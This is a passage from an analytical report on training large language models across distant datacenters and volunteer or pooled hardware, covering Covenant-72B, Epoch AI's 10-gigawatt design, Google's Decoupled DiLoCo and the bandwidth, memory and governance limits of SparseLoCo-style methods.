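| Approximate compute (10²³ FLOP) | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| Training setting | Internet, approved participants | Internet, approved participants | Internet, open to anyone | Single organization's cluster | Single organization's cluster |
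| MMLU (percent) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| HellaSwag (percent) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B did slightly better than both conventional models on MMLU and slightly worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Training LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, took almost twice as much compute. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in data, tokenizers, training recipes and number of tokens.

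The difference in data probably favors Covenant-72B. Its training data came mostly from DCLM, a filtered collection of web text released after LLaMA-2, and its last 14 billion tokens included instructions, mathematics and code. Good data can raise scores on academic exams considerably without extra computation. K2 is a fairer comparison because it is closer to Covenant-72B in size and number of training tokens, and the two models perform about equally. Measuring precisely how pooling affects performance would require training the same model on the same data in one cluster. Lidin and colleagues did this only with small models, where their method matched or beat ordinary training on some of the same tests.

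The result still answers the doubt that INTELLECT-1 and Consilience raised, by showing that a pool of strangers' servers can produce a model about as good as expected for the amount of computing used. That amount was modest by 2026 standards, and Clark describes the model as one that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

### What followed on the same network

The team that organized Covenant-72B left Bittensor a month after publishing its results. On 10 April 2026 it accused Jacob Steeves, one of the network's founders, of controlling the network single-handedly and suspending payments to the team's projects. Own Your Mind, which covered the dispute within hours, noted that only one side had given its account. BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain services, says in its post *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* that other participants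 restarted the projects from the open-source code.

Steeves then rebuilt the training project under the name Teutonic and promised a model with a trillion parameters, 14 times the size of Covenant-72B. "We are going to train 1 Trillion," Steeves wrote, in a message that TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reproduced. BlockEden.xyz gave the date as mid-to-late May 2026. There is no sign that the run ever began.

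Teutonic held a contest instead. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the documentation of the resulting model, participants competed from 2 June to 10 August 2026 to improve a shared checkpoint. Each trained a copy separately, using any data and hardware. If a copy predicted a test sample of text better than the current best by a clear margin, it became the new starting point for everyone. This happened in 203 of 2,163 comparisons.

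The contest was decentralized in that nobody assigned the work, but it was not pooled training. The network kept the winner's update and discarded the rest, never combining updates from different participants, so more than 90 percent of the challenges added nothing directly to the model. One participant with a powerful cluster could in principle have produced every winning version. The contest also shows little about how far data parallelism can scale, because each new best model was one participant's work, built on the previous winner.

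The contest nevertheless produced a good small model, Teutonic-I. It has 8.6 billion parameters, although its makers market it as a 10-billion-parameter model, and it scored 75.3 percent on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. Nobody has independently reproduced the scores, according to the documentation, which also doesn't identify the contest's 12 datasets or indicate whether anyone checked them for test questions.

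In August 2026, greyAll posted a larger starting model, described in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. It has about 110 billion parameters, of which some 7.3 billion are active per token, and its weights were still random when it was posted. It has about a ninth of the parameters that Steeves had promised.

### Pools of single rented chips and of whole clusters

Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos also works on Bittensor, argues that Covenant-72B was wrong to have every participant hold a complete replica, because the model then can't be larger than the smallest participant's memory allows. Adding participants speeds up training but doesn't allow a larger model. Cruz also thinks that at $50 an hour "almost no one can join". Macrocosmos therefore splits the model into stages, as Pluralis does, so that one rented GPU is enough to take part.

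Orion-100B tested this with 48 A100s, an older NVIDIA datacenter chip, in five datacenters across the United States. Macrocosmos rented the chips from several providers for at least $1.25 an hour each. They held three replicas of a 100-billion-parameter model, with 16 chips per replica, and compressed the activations they passed on by a factor of 64. Cruz reports that training ran at about 65 percent of single-datacenter speed and spent about 18 percent of the time synchronizing.

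One replica's chips cost $20 an hour, two-fifths the price of a Covenant-class server. This makes joining cheaper, but each unit of theoretical speed costs roughly 40 percent more, because the server's eight B200s have about 3.6 times the theoretical speed of the replica's 16 older A100s. Cruz hopes to close this gap by using machines that providers rent out at a steep discount because they can take them back at short notice. Orion-100B used no such machines and admitted no outside participants.

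The run also lasted only about two days. Macrocosmos stopped it after 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At the same pace, the 48 chips would need about four years to process 1 trillion tokens, so the run shows that the connections work but not that the result would be a good model. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that a developer trained a 176-billion-parameter model across four nodes connected by the internet, but a similar caution applies. More parameters make each exchange harder, but how much a model learns depends on how long the training continues.

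Other projects have used larger units, which suit DiLoCo because it works best with a few replicas that each have fast internal links. 0G Labs applied its low-communication training method, DiLoCoX, to a 107-billion-parameter model, about one and a half times the size of Covenant-72B. In November 2026, Core Automation trained a model of about 32 billion parameters across two clusters some 9,000 miles apart. The clusters had different hardware and were connected at 25 gigabits per second, fast enough to send the whole model once, at 16 bits per parameter, in about 20 seconds.

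Core Automation's run comes closer to what a coalition would need than the runs with identical servers do, because two universities or two governments would rarely have bought the same chips in the same year, and their clusters might well be an ocean apart. But one company controlled both clusters, so it could decide on the software, the schedule and the use of the model without negotiating with anyone. The run therefore supports the technical case for pools of large clusters but doesn't test whether separate owners could agree on those decisions.

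### Pooling between countries

Governments could pool computers they already own. A country with one research supercomputer could contribute part of it to a common model, share the cost with others and have a say in the languages and values the model reflects. Kryś and colleagues add that data need not leave the country, because each site could train its replica on its own records and send out only updates. Updates can still reveal something about the data behind them, so the most sensitive records would need further protection.

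A European project shows both the ambition and how far it is from pooled training. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes the work of EUROPA, a consortium of the company Domyn and two German research institutes, Fraunhofer IAIS and IIS. EUROPA won an open European competition to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters and support for all 24 official EU languages. Its experiments used a configuration with 952 billion parameters, about 33 billion of them active per token.

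All of this happened on one computer, JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in Germany. JUPITER is publicly funded, and hundreds of projects share it. In the four-way scheme that Kryś and colleagues proposed, EUROPA comes close to the empty quadrant, where several parties use hardware in one location. However, EUROPA's partners pooled expertise and political support and used a public machine instead of contributing their own clusters.

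EUROPA also shows why sharing one machine is attractive. Each chip at first processed only 90 tokens per second. The rate rose to about 1,300 after the engineers reduced communication and moved some data out of the chips' own memory. With 384 chips, that is about 500,000 tokens per second, enough to process a trillion tokens in 23 days. By the standard estimate, those chips did about a third more arithmetic per second than all the servers contributing to Covenant-72B at an average moment.

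These figures describe training speed, not a finished model. They also show how demanding it is to train such a model even inside a single building. Each chip in JUPITER can exchange about 25 gigabytes per second with other servers, and Simpson treats even that as a bottleneck, which the engineers had to mask by transferring data while the chips were computing. Splitting one replica between two countries would be unworkable without heavy compression.

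Two countries could instead give each supercomputer its own replica of the model and synchronize rarely. At 16 bits per parameter, the 952-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.9 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could transfer that in two and a half minutes, which is acceptable if the sites exchange updates at most once an hour. Each site would still need several hundred suitable chips to hold and train its replica. For countries that have them, bandwidth looks like a smaller problem than reaching an agreement.

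### Schedules, contracts, export rules and control of the weights

A pooled run needs all its members at roughly the same time, but public supercomputers divide their hours among many research groups, and a company that rents out servers may have promised them to customers. Covenant-72B could handle members leaving because they were small and replaceable. Losing one of 17 servers cut the run's computing power by 6 percent until another took over, whereas losing one of three national clusters would cut it by a third, with no spare supercomputer to replace it. Using a few large members reduces the loss of quality from having many replicas, but it makes the pool dependent on each of them.

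Differences in speed cause a similar problem. Covenant-72B limited them by setting a high minimum for everyone's hardware, although Lidin and colleagues report that some participants contributed more. In a coalition, members with different chips can work for the same length of time and submit what they have finished, as long as the averaging gives more weight to those who processed more data. They would also have to agree on how to value each contribution, because counting chips would give members with older equipment more credit than counting tokens would.

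Covenant-72B made joining easy by using automatic payments instead of negotiated contracts. The April 2026 dispute shows a weakness of that arrangement. The participants had a rule for valuing an update, but according to the departing team, one founder could cut off payments to an entire project. A written contract would not prevent such a dispute, but it could specify who decides, how much notice a member must give and who pays for the computing if the run stops early. Governments would probably insist on these terms before committing a supercomputer for months.

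Export rules affect a pool mainly by limiting which chips its members can buy. Kryś and colleagues emphasize that low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power but doesn't reduce the amount they need. A country that can't buy advanced chips therefore has little to contribute, however good its internet connection is. If it rents servers abroad, it depends on the host country's rules. If a member also restricted the export of model weights, every synchronization could raise a legal question, because the updates let each site reconstruct the latest model.

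Rules based on the size of a training run are harder to apply when no single provider sees all of it. Kryś and colleagues worry that someone could divide a run among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold. A pool that wasn't trying to avoid the threshold would look much the same from outside. A server that contributed to Covenant-72B throughout did about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 6 percent of the total, and its owner or cloud provider did not need to know about the rest. Regulators who rely on providers' reports would miss such a run unless the organizer reported the total.

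Controlling the weights is simple if the members intend to publish them. Covenant AI released Covenant-72B under the Apache license, which lets anyone use and modify it, so no participant gained anything by keeping a private copy. A coalition that wants to sell its model, or keep it from rivals, faces a harder problem, because every member of a data-parallel run holds a complete, up-to-date copy. Any member could leave with it, and a thief would need to break into only the least secure site.

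The members could split the model so that no site has all of it, as Pluralis wants to do with volunteers. They would have to send activations between countries throughout the run, and training would stop if the only site with a particular stage withdrew. Alternatively, they could put all the hardware in one jointly run datacenter, which would be easier to guard but would require everyone to trust the host country. If each member keeps a full replica, the members have to agree before training starts on who may use the model, because afterwards a member that dislikes the terms can continue with its own copy.

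## The case that long-distance training mainly serves the largest developers

If distant chips can train one model together, the developers that own the most chips across the most sites have the most to combine. They can also afford private fiber between their sites and copy any method that a volunteer network or a pool publishes. A company that owns all of its datacenters can also skip the negotiations that pooled clusters require.

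The largest developers also have a pressing reason to train across distant sites, because they are the ones who run out of local power. John Ketchum, the head of the largest US electric utility, NextEra, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Epoch AI reports that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to sign very large contracts, because a young company such as OpenAI could go bankrupt and leave them with power lines that nobody needs. These limits don't affect a pool the size of Covenant-72B's, whose 17 or so contributing servers would have drawn roughly 0.4 megawatts, including cooling.

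In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 one developer could gather about 8 gigawatts across the United States for a single training run, with a range of 2 to 45, compared with 1 to 5 gigawatts on a single campus. It expected AI datacenters to have about 30 gigawatts in total, and assumed that the largest company would have a third of that and devote 80 percent of its share to one run. By the same calculation, a developer with 1 percent of the capacity would have about a quarter of a gigawatt for a run. That would fit on one campus, so such a developer would have little reason to link distant sites.

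Small parties can still gain more in proportion. Covenant-72B's participants trained about 17 times faster together than any of them could have alone, while a company that joins two equal campuses only doubles its speed. But the company owns all of its combined computing power, and the 17 participants have to share theirs. The claim that long-distance training mainly serves the largest developers is therefore about who ends up with the most computing power, and it can be true even if smaller parties also benefit.

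### Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run

The most detailed support for this case is a design that Epoch AI published in October 2025. Epoch AI wanted to know whether a developer that couldn't get 10 gigawatts of power in one place could draw it from many places and still train a model efficiently. Nobody has built the proposed network or trained the model.

Epoch AI picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a datacenter beside each one, with a 4,800-kilometer fiber ring connecting the sites. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2 percent of what it could over a year, because it runs only when demand peaks. Epoch AI concedes that these particular plants probably couldn't supply that much power, and uses them as a stand-in for what the surrounding grid might supply.

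Ten gigawatts would run about 3.7 million NVIDIA GPUs. At 30 percent of their theoretical speed, they could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as much as Grok 4, the largest run at the time, and 100,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI imagined using it to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for any one token, on 2,000 trillion tokens of text. Every site would hold a replica and exchange gradients at every step, without DiLoCo's reductions in communication. This is a hard test because a real developer would probably use much of the computing for reinforcement learning and generating training data, which need far less communication.

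The calculation compares the time between updates with the time an exchange takes:

1. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size more text hardly improves an update. Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments and put this limit at 1.1 billion tokens.
2. Dividing 2,000 trillion tokens by 1.1 billion gives about 1.8 million updates.
3. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so each update can take about 4.8 seconds, or roughly 5.
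4. Epoch AI allows synchronization to lengthen the run by at most 5 percent, which leaves about 250 milliseconds for each exchange.
5. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a signal needs 24 milliseconds to go around the ring. The switches at all 23 sites together add less than one millisecond.
6. At 16 bits each, 72 trillion gradients amount to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A link that carries 6 petabits per second can send them in about 190 milliseconds.
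7. Distance and data together take about 220 milliseconds, which is inside the limit.

Distance accounts for only about a tenth of the delay. The main requirement is bandwidth of 6 petabits per second, which is 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Epoch AI's design would reach that rate with about 120 pairs of fibers side by side, each carrying 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second.

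Connecting the 23 sites costs about $410 million, less than half a percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI expects the datacenters to cost. The racks of GPUs cost a further $150 billion. Burying the fiber costs about $53,000 per kilometer and the material another $6,700, or $290 million for the whole ring. Switches at the sites cost about $120 million.

That total is probably too low because Epoch AI's cost breakdown doesn't list the optical transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. The ring would need about 350,000 of them, one at each end of every channel. If each cost $10,000, they would add $3.5 billion and raise the network's cost to about 4 percent of the cost of construction. The network would still cost less than 2 percent as much as the buildings and racks combined, so even a large error in the estimate wouldn't change the conclusion.

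The batch size matters much more. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model whose developers published their methods, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the 10-gigawatt run would need 32 million updates, one every 0.27 seconds. Five percent of that is 14 milliseconds, less than a signal needs to go around the ring, so no amount of bandwidth would meet the limit. The developer would have to synchronize less often or send gradients while the chips were still computing, an overlap that Epoch AI left out of its calculation to be cautious. The design shows that 4,800 kilometers of fiber is affordable, but the conclusion that a run could exchange gradients at every step over that distance relies on extrapolating to batches many times larger than DeepSeek-V3's.

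### Why large developers would still rather have one campus

Epoch AI does not expect companies to choose such a network if they can avoid it. Each long link adds a point of failure, and engineers have to coordinate checkpoints and schedules across sites. The developer also has to find skilled builders in many places and get permits from several states for the datacenters and the fiber between them. A single campus is also a safer investment because it can run any method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that may not work across them because they need constant communication. Crusoe, a datacenter company, has designed a single site in Wyoming to start at 1.8 gigawatts and grow to as much as 10.

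Epoch AI forecasts that developers will first secure as much power as they can in one place and turn to distant sites only when they can't get enough. Above 10 gigawatts, it expects them to prefer a network of sites ranging from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each. One reason is that even the strongest transmission lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Another is that the grid has a lot of unused capacity, scattered over many regions. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this capacity comes to 76 gigawatts if datacenters cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year when demand peaks.

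The ability to train across several regions can be a valuable fallback, even for a developer that would rather not use it. With it, the developer doesn't depend on any one utility, so a utility that refuses to supply 5 gigawatts can delay the developer but probably not stop it. Epoch AI concludes for this reason that power shortages are unlikely to significantly slow the growth of AI training. Smaller developers need this fallback less because they can find enough power in one place.

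### What developers have done so far

Several large developers have trained a model in more than one place, but they have disclosed very little about the distances.

| Model | Parameters | Distance between sites | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Product |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Undisclosed | Probably neighboring buildings | Product |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Product |
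| NVIDIA's run of May 2025 | 340 billion | About 1,000 kilometers | Test |
| Google's run of 2026 | 12 billion | Four regions of the US | Test |

Only tests have spanned long distances. The products show that multi-site training works for models people use, but not that it works across a continent.

To train Gemini Ultra, Google connected groups of 4,096 of its TPU chips, with one replica of the model per group. According to Lockwood's notes, *multicluster training*, the groups synchronized at every step, both within and between datacenters. The datacenters may have been close together. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) describes three Google sites about 15 miles from one another around Omaha and Council Bluffs, on the Nebraska-Iowa border, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. Light crosses 50 miles of fiber in less than half a millisecond.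 If Google used sites like these, Gemini Ultra's training avoided most of the delay that Epoch AI's ring would have.

Gemini 2.5's training may not really count as a multi-campus run. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained the model in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all on one campus in Ohio, but it bases this on its own estimate of how many chips the run needed.

GPT-4.5 is better evidence of why a developer would use several sites. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the computing power the model required "was not available as part of one cluster". So a leading developer had outgrown its largest cluster and combined several. But Tootoonchian didn't say where the clusters were, and two clusters can be on the same campus. In a paper on power fluctuations, OpenAI mentions jobs that occupy "multiple datacenters in the same grid",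 which suggests that the sites are spread across a region rather than a continent.

NVIDIA's test comes closest to Epoch AI's design, because it used data parallelism and a large model over a known distance. But it involved two sites, not 23, and a signal needs only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers of fiber. NVIDIA also sells networking equipment, so it had a commercial reason to show such a run is possible.

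Microsoft has described the most ambitious plans. It wants to link large AI datacenters in different regions and expects its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to use several gigawatts. In 2025 Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, said the company's network for AI supports up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of what one link in Epoch AI's ring would carry. If all of that capacity were available between two sites, it could send the gradients of a 2-trillion-parameter model in about 80 milliseconds, fast enough for models much larger than any model of known size in the table. Guthrie was describing the network's capacity rather than a model Microsoft had trained on it.

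These disclosures cover models from 2023 to 2025 and don't show how developers trained the frontier models of 2026. Patel and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers had almost stopped publishing how they keep very large runs going, because the methods had become too valuable. Developers can keep the location of a run private just as easily, so their silence about a newer model is weak evidence either way.

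Suppliers at least expect the largest customers to want links between distant datacenters. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls this "scale-across", to distinguish it from adding chips to a server or servers to a building. NVIDIA has also proposed adding communication between datacenters to NCCL, the software its GPUs use to exchange data. In June 2026, *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the chip company Marvell would start giving customers early units of new interconnects later that year. By November, Google, Cisco and Marvell were all working on scale-across networking for clusters of more than 100,000 chips that had outgrown single datacenters, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). These products and plans don't show how many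 developers have used such links for a frontier run.

### Google's test on ordinary connections

For its 12-billion-parameter run, Google changed the training method to suit the bandwidth it had rather than buying enough bandwidth for the usual method. It placed eight replicas of the model around the United States, with three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The method, Decoupled DiLoCo, sends one of the model's 24 fragments at each step, so it reconciles each fragment once every 24 steps.

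The run was about as fast as one with all eight replicas in the same datacenter. Ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard announced the result as "more than 20 times faster", but *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", since Google would reserve bandwidth in advance for a large run. The test therefore shows how much the method helps when nobody has prepared the network, not that it would beat ordinary training on a network like the one Epoch AI designed.

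Google measured the loss of quality on other models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. That model averaged 68.0 percent on text tests after Decoupled DiLoCo and 67.8 percent after conventional training. On tests with images, it averaged 55.3 percent after Decoupled DiLoCo and 56.2 percent after conventional training. The announcement gives overall averages of 64.1 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 percent for conventional training. These differences hardly matter, but the models are far smaller than those that would need several campuses.

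The method is also meant to cope with hardware failures, which become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips will have a failure about every 26 seconds. In Google's simulations of such a cluster, a conventional run did useful work 27 percent of the time. The figure was 58 percent for a run that could drop the broken chips and continue with the rest, and 88 percent for a run with eight decoupled replicas, because a failure interrupted only one replica. Douillard's announcement compares the 88 percent with the 27 percent rather than with the 58 percent from the better conventional method, which makes the improvement look larger.

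Only the largest developers have to deal with failures on such a scale. According to Tootoonchian, OpenAI would need better fault tolerance to scale up another tenfold after GPT-4.5. Decoupled training could be worth adopting for its fault tolerance alone, even on a single campus. A developer that adopted it for this reason would find it much easier to add a distant site later.

It could also put idle chips to use. Google simulated a run that began with four replicas and borrowed four more whenever spare chips were available elsewhere. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the run finished in 75 percent of the original time. With ordinary data parallelism, it took 2 percent longer than the original, because moving the model to the new chips and synchronizing over long distances took more time than the extra chips saved. The replicas can also use different generations of chips. These features would suit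 a pool too, but a company with datacenters in many regions, all with quiet hours and aging chips, can use them without needing other owners to agree.

### Whether new algorithms make private fiber unnecessary

The 2026 test also supports an objection to this case, because it needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second over existing connections. If developers no longer need private fiber, the largest companies seem to lose an advantage, and a group of universities could link its clusters as easily as Google does.

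This is partly right, because bandwidth does not have to exclude a group that already owns large clusters but can't afford thousands of kilometers of new cable. But the bandwidth a run needs depends on the size of its model. Suppose the developer of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model used Google's schedule, reconciling every parameter once in 24 steps, and sent only 4 bits for each, a degree of compression that raised the loss by just 0.09 percent in Google's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model. Each link would have to carry about 2.5 terabits per second. That is 2,400 times less than in Epoch AI's design and only about 1 percent of the capacity of the MAREA cable, so renting might well be enough. It is also at least 500 times what Google used for its 12-billion-parameter model. Reconciling every 500 steps, as in the original DiLoCo experiment, would lower the requirement to about 120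 gigabits per second but would probably reduce quality somewhat.

Cheaper links do little to close the gap between large and small developers, because links are a small part of the total cost. In Epoch AI's design, a rival who got the whole network for free would save $410 million but still need about $240 billion for datacenters and chips. An algorithm that replaces the fiber removes the smallest cost for large and small developers alike, and it also spares the largest ones the permits and years of construction that fiber requires.

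Large developers also tend to get these algorithms first. DiLoCo came from Google DeepMind, and Prime Intellect, which had far less hardware, adopted it afterwards. Large developers can also learn from smaller projects. Google's researchers discuss Covenant-72B and SWARM in their review of related work and note that most compression methods can be combined with DiLoCo. A better method would be hard to keep secret in a volunteer network or an open pool, since every participant needs a copy of the software. A patent might slow a large company's adoption of the method, but it would conflict with the openness that many of these projects promise.

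A large developer can't copy other people's willingness to lend their hardware. The owner of a gaming PC or the operator of a national supercomputer might contribute to a public model but refuse to help Google. Such machines would add to the computing power of a volunteer network or a pool, but not to any company's. A company could offer to pay the owners, as Microsoft has proposed for gaming PCs, but some would presumably still refuse.

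## Whether technical results carry over from one arrangement to another

A published training method may not suit the hardware that another group owns. Supporters of one arrangement still tend to cite successes from another. Epoch AI, for example, draws on Google's DiLoCo experiments, INTELLECT-1's servers and Pluralis' pipeline method to conclude that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible. Whether that holds for a particular network depends on the speed of its links, the memory in each node and the number of replicas it has to run. Covenant-72B is a convenient test case because Lidin and colleagues published its exact size (72,747,327,488 parameters) and the settings they used to compress its updates.

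### Bandwidth

At 32 bits per parameter, a full copy of the model or of an update to it is 2.33 terabits, and the time needed to send it depends greatly on the link.

| Link | Uncompressed copy | Update compressed 146-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Typical home upload (60 megabits per second) | 10.8 hours | 4.4 minutes |
| Core Automation's link between two clusters (25 gigabits per second) | 93 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
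| Epoch AI's proposed fiber ring (6 petabits per second) | 0.4 milliseconds | 0.003 milliseconds |

A home line would take 20 minutes × 32, or about 11 hours, to send a single uncompressed update, while each of Covenant-72B's rounds lasts only 20 minutes. A developer with the proposed ring, by contrast, would have no reason to compress anything.

Covenant-72B used a method called SparseLoCo. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, built it from DiLoCo by shrinking the message and dropping the outer momentum. At the end of a round, each replica goes through five steps:

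1. It computes its parameter difference Δ, as in DiLoCo, and adds most of what it held back in earlier rounds: e ← 0.95e + Δ.
2. It cuts e into blocks of 4,096 numbers and picks the 64 largest in each block, ignoring their signs. This is the sparsification.
3. It rounds each of these numbers to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits, and adds 12 bits to record the number's position in the block.
4. It subtracts what it is about to send from e and keeps the remainder for the next round. This is called error feedback.
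5. It downloads the other replicas' messages, averages them with its own and applies the result to the shared model.

A block of 4,096 numbers normally takes 131,072 bits. The message replaces it with 64 × 14 = 896 bits, which gives the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report. Error feedback keeps small but persistent changes from getting lost. If a parameter ought to move by 0.01 in every round, that change alone may never rank among the 64 largest in its block, but after ten rounds the stored amount has grown to 0.08 and is much more likely to rank among them.

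Sending so little did little harm in one test, which trained a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas and 15 steps between exchanges. SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70 when it sent 3 percent of the numbers, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo, which sent all of them, and 2.69 for ordinary training. Sarfi and colleagues, who ran the test, believe that the stored remainder does much the same job as DiLoCo's outer momentum.

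The right amount to send, however, depends on the interval between exchanges. In the small experiments, when SparseLoCo sent 1.6 percent of the numbers, as Covenant-72B did, it had a lower loss than DiLoCo with 15 steps between exchanges (2.74 against 2.76) but a higher one with 50 (2.89 against 2.81). Covenant-72B used an interval between these, 30 steps, and a model about 140 times as large. The largest model on which Sarfi and colleagues compared SparseLoCo with ordinary training had 2 billion parameters, and the losses were 2.36 and 2.34 respectively.

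### An unexplained figure in the Covenant-72B report

Lidin and colleagues report that participants communicated for only 70 seconds after each 20-minute round, so they spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. They also report that each node's connection was limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which is inconsistent with those times.

One compressed update is 15.9 gigabits. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second takes 2 minutes and 25 seconds, twice the reported total communication time. Downloading 16 other participants' updates at 500 megabits per second takes another 8.5 minutes. At those speeds, the participants would have spent only about 65 percent of their time computing.

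The mismatch remains unexplained. The figures would roughly agree if the limits applied to each of a server's eight GPUs, because the whole server could then download at 4 gigabits per second and fetch the 16 updates in about 64 seconds. But Lidin and colleagues specify "each node", and Sarfi and colleagues, who give the same 70 seconds for a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, attribute the limits to a single "test node". The figures would agree equally well if "megabits" were a mistake for "megabytes", which are eight times larger. Stronger compression doesn't explain the gap. Even with the sparsest setting in SparseLoCo's main comparison, an update would be about 6.2 gigabits, and downloading 16 of them would take more than three minutes.

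The run is good evidence that SparseLoCo works over connections of several gigabits per second, which are common in datacenters, but weak evidence that 500 megabits per second is enough.

Home connections are slower than either figure. At 200 megabits per second, the minimum download speed that Pluralis required, a volunteer would need 21 minutes to fetch 16 updates, slightly longer than the training that produced them. Each volunteer's downloads grow with the number of participants, because everyone fetches everyone else's update. With 1,000 participants, the downloads would take almost nine hours per round even at 500 megabits per second. A network of that size would have to let a central server add up the updates first, or give each machine only part of the model to update.

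Exchanging updates less often also reduces the bandwidth needed, but only up to a point. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, by Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google, includes a simulation of training Llama 3 405B across several sites. In the simulation, ordinary data parallelism needs 126.5 gigabits per second to spend half the time computing. DiLoCo needs 2 gigabits per second with 100 steps between exchanges and 0.7 with 300. Even 0.7 gigabits per second, which is modest for a datacenter, is more than ten times a typical home upload speed.

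It isn't clear that very long intervals between synchronizations suit large models. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that longer ones did less harm as models grew. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports the opposite for 1,000 steps, which hardly affected a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The two results may be compatible, because the intervals differ and the smallest model in the second comparison also trained on different text. If the second result holds, it would affect volunteer networks most, because they have the slowest links and so need the longest intervals.

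### Memory

Even with faster links, home computers would not have enough memory to join a run like Covenant-72B. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages. For Covenant-72B, that is 1.16 terabytes, not counting activations.

A server with eight B200s has about 1.4 terabytes of GPU memory, just enough to hold a replica. SparseLoCo's stored remainder would take up another 0.29 terabytes at 32 bits per number, which would exceed that limit. A server never needs the remainder and the optimizer's averages at the same time, so Lidin and colleagues moved the remainder out of GPU memory during training and swapped it with the averages when preparing an update.

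A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s, the kind used to train INTELLECT-1, has 0.64 terabytes of GPU memory. It could not hold a replica of Covenant-72B without moving much more data out of that memory. Memory therefore also limits which pooled clusters can use the method.

For a home computer the gap is far larger. Holding one replica would take 49 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Even with a leaner optimizer, a replica would not fit on one card, because the weights alone fill 145 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than six such cards can hold. At 16 bytes per parameter, one card can train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is enough for CrowdGPT's small model but little else. Any method that puts a full replica on every node therefore excludes volunteers' machines from training large models, however well it compresses the updates.

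Splitting the model among home machines, as Pluralis does, removes this obstacle and makes the updates smaller. If 49 machines shared one replica, each would handle about a forty-ninth of the update, or 325 megabits after SparseLoCo's compression. A home line could upload that in about five seconds. But the machines would also have to pass activations to one another for every piece of text, which Covenant-72B did only inside each server. Covenant-72B's 94.5 percent therefore does not predict how such a network would perform.

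### How quality changes with the number of replicas

Even with unlimited memory and fast links, each additional replica in a DiLoCo run usually makes the resulting model somewhat worse. The most careful measurements for small numbers of replicas come from Charles and colleagues. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism and with one, two, four and eight DiLoCo replicas. The replicas synchronized every 30 steps. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and for every combination they searched for the best learning rates and batch size. They then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

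Splitting training across replicas raised the loss less for larger models. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion parameters, the largest size Charles and colleagues trained with that many replicas. With two replicas, DiLoCo's loss first fell below that of ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters, and it was still lower at 10 billion. The trend is less clear with four replicas, where the loss was 0.3 percent higher than in ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.2 percent higher at 4 billion and 0.3 percent higher at 10 billion.

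Two of their findings could help even a developer with a single datacenter. DiLoCo with only one replica, which saves no communication, did slightly better than ordinary training at every model size tested, apparently because of the extra momentum step. DiLoCo also tolerated larger batches, so a developer could use more chips at once and finish sooner.

Epoch AI took its compute penalties, 1.5-fold for eight replicas and about 6-fold for 10,000, from this study. The derivation goes roughly as follows:

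1. In ordinary training, the loss fell in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters.
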